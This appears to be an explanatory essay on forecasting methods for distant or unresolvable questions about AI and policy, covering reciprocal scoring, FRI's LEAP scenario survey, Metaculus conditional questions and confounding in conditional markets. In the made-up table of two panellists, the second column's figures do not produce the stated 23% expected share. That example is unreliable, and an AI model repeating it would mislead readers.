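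The method relies on people expecting others to look for the truth. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could agree on zero without any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone.

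If everyone knows that Anna always does the modelling, Bob and Charlie can no longer rely on easy answers. They have to match her, so they need to do the modelling too, provided they expect the same work to lead to the same answer. This is why Karger and colleagues recommend using forecasters with strong records. If people expect the other group to be lazy or biased, they can win by predicting its mistakes.

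In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or no scoring for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. The questions covered topics such as vaccinations, commodity prices and the weather, according to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten post. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it doesn't show that their forecasts would be accurate decades ahead.

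The main weakness of scoring forecasters against another group's median is that it rewards conformity. A specialist who thinks an AI milestone has a 30% chance by 2035, but expects the other group's median to be 10%, should expect to score best by answering 10%. In the 2022 tournament, a specialist scored against the superforecasters would have done best by repeating their 2.3% forecast for Mathematical Olympiad gold, however strong the evidence for a higher figure.

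Karger and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if only two of them can read the article's language, that chance rises to 81%. Large teams also help less when everyone has seen the same evidence and disagrees about what it means, which is common in arguments about AI progress.

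In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use reciprocal scoring for such questions, alongside ordinary scores. They argue that even modest improvements in forecasts over the next one to five years could save an enormous number of lives in expectation. That is a reasonable case for trying the method, though it assumes better forecasts would lead to better decisions.

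*Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests a similar approach for markets. To forecast an event in 2100, a platform could ask traders what the market price will be in five years, then repeat the question every five years until the last group bets on the outcome itself. Suppose a trader knows that an event priced at 50% has a 52% chance. Holding an ordinary contract for five years would earn about 4% in total, even if the price rose to 52%. Betting correctly on which range the next price will fall into could double the trader's money. But every group except the last would be betting on the next group's opinion, so a shared mistake could last for decades.

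### What did LEAP's scenario question measure?

LEAP used intersubjective resolution in its first survey to ask about AI progress in general. Its researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of that year, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts' average answer for that scenario was 23%.

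The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the predicted share of votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

Two panellists with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%, as in this made-up example.

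| | First panellist | Second panellist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 86% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 16% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

For the first panellist, the expected share is 0.10 × 86 + 0.90 × 16 = 23. If everyone were certain to recognise rapid progress when it happened, and never to see it when it hadn't, the expected share would equal the probability of rapid progress. People would recognise a volcanic eruption almost that reliably, so a panel isn't needed to decide whether one has happened. Panels are most useful when people may disagree about what happened, and in those cases the expected share can be far from the probability.

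One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, argued that predicting the panel's later judgement gives researchers something to score, so they can reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The author also defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they referred to the best match among three scenarios. Being able to score answers is a good reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities.

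By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but some panellists may have made the same mistake that was in the original report and given their own probability of rapid progress. LEAP could avoid this by asking for both numbers and scoring only the predicted share.

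### What would a policy change?

Policymakers often want to know what will happen if they, or an AI company, take a particular step. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* paired that condition with a question about the date of AGI. The 15 forecasters' combined date was May 2030 if three labs constrained capabilities and April 2028 if they didn't. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that this restraint would delay AGI by about two years.

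The condition resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast, and nobody can ever check it. The remaining forecast now addresses the same question as Metaculus' main question on AGI, where a much larger crowd gave a median of November 2030. The small group's date is more than two and a half years earlier, perhaps because some of its forecasts are old. That gap is larger than the supposed effect of restraint, so the two forecasts are very weak evidence of what restraint would do.

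Cancelled branches also weaken the incentive to trade. Suppose a law requiring licences for powerful AI has a 5% chance of passing, and a trader finds a 10-cent error in the price of a contract that is cancelled unless the law passes. Because the exchange will probably refund everyone, the trader can expect to earn only half a cent per contract, and the money is tied up in the meantime.

Conditional prices can be accurate and still badly mislead when danger itself prompts a government to act. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, half contain serious warning signs about AI, and a licensing law reduces the risk of disaster in both halves.

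| | Futures with the law | Disasters with the law | Futures without it | Disasters without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious warning signs | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No serious warning signs | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Total | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 46 (9.2%) |

Passing the law in all 1,000 futures would produce a disaster in 11% of them, compared with 17% if it never passed. Yet accurate conditional prices would be 16.4% with the law and 9.2% without it, which would make the law look dangerous. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates in a pandemic.

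The error in the Metaculus pair could go in either direction. Labs might hold back because their models had become alarmingly capable, in which case AGI would probably be close anyway, or because progress had stalled and they would give up little by doing so.

Karger and colleagues address this problem by asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same at first, so forecasters can ignore the reasons a government might have for acting. Nobody can observe the answer, so the researchers use reciprocal scoring. In their second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the two groups reached similar conclusions. *Mantic Monday 11/15* found their ranking of the policies broadly consistent with a well-regarded study of pandemic measures. But it warned that forecasters might produce the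 same ranking by finding that study, so the match is weak evidence that the method works.

Randomising the decision would be more reliable. If a coin toss determined whether the law passed, the warning signs would be equally common with and without it, and accurate prices would be 11% and 17%. Legislatures are unlikely to decide a licensing law this way, but a regulator could randomly choose which AI companies get extra inspections first.

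A government could also promise to randomise only 1% of its decisions and have the market refund all bets on the rest. That would preserve the causal comparison, but a trader who found a 10-cent error would expect to earn at most a tenth of a cent per contract. There seems to be no published test of either approach on AI policy.

Automated forecasters could instead estimate many conditional probabilities and combine them. In the table, comparing futures with the same warning signs correctly shows that the law lowers the risk, from 30% to 20% in one row and from 4% to 2% in the other. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about. Some of the best Metaculus bots cost $1.40 a question, so using one to forecast every combination would cost about $1,400.

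At least one company already does something like this, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works. The results would be misleading if the software left out an important factor, such as the warning signs, or if its forecasts for the individual combinations were poor. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and would probably improve gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to have a better measure of the AI systems' ability within a few months.
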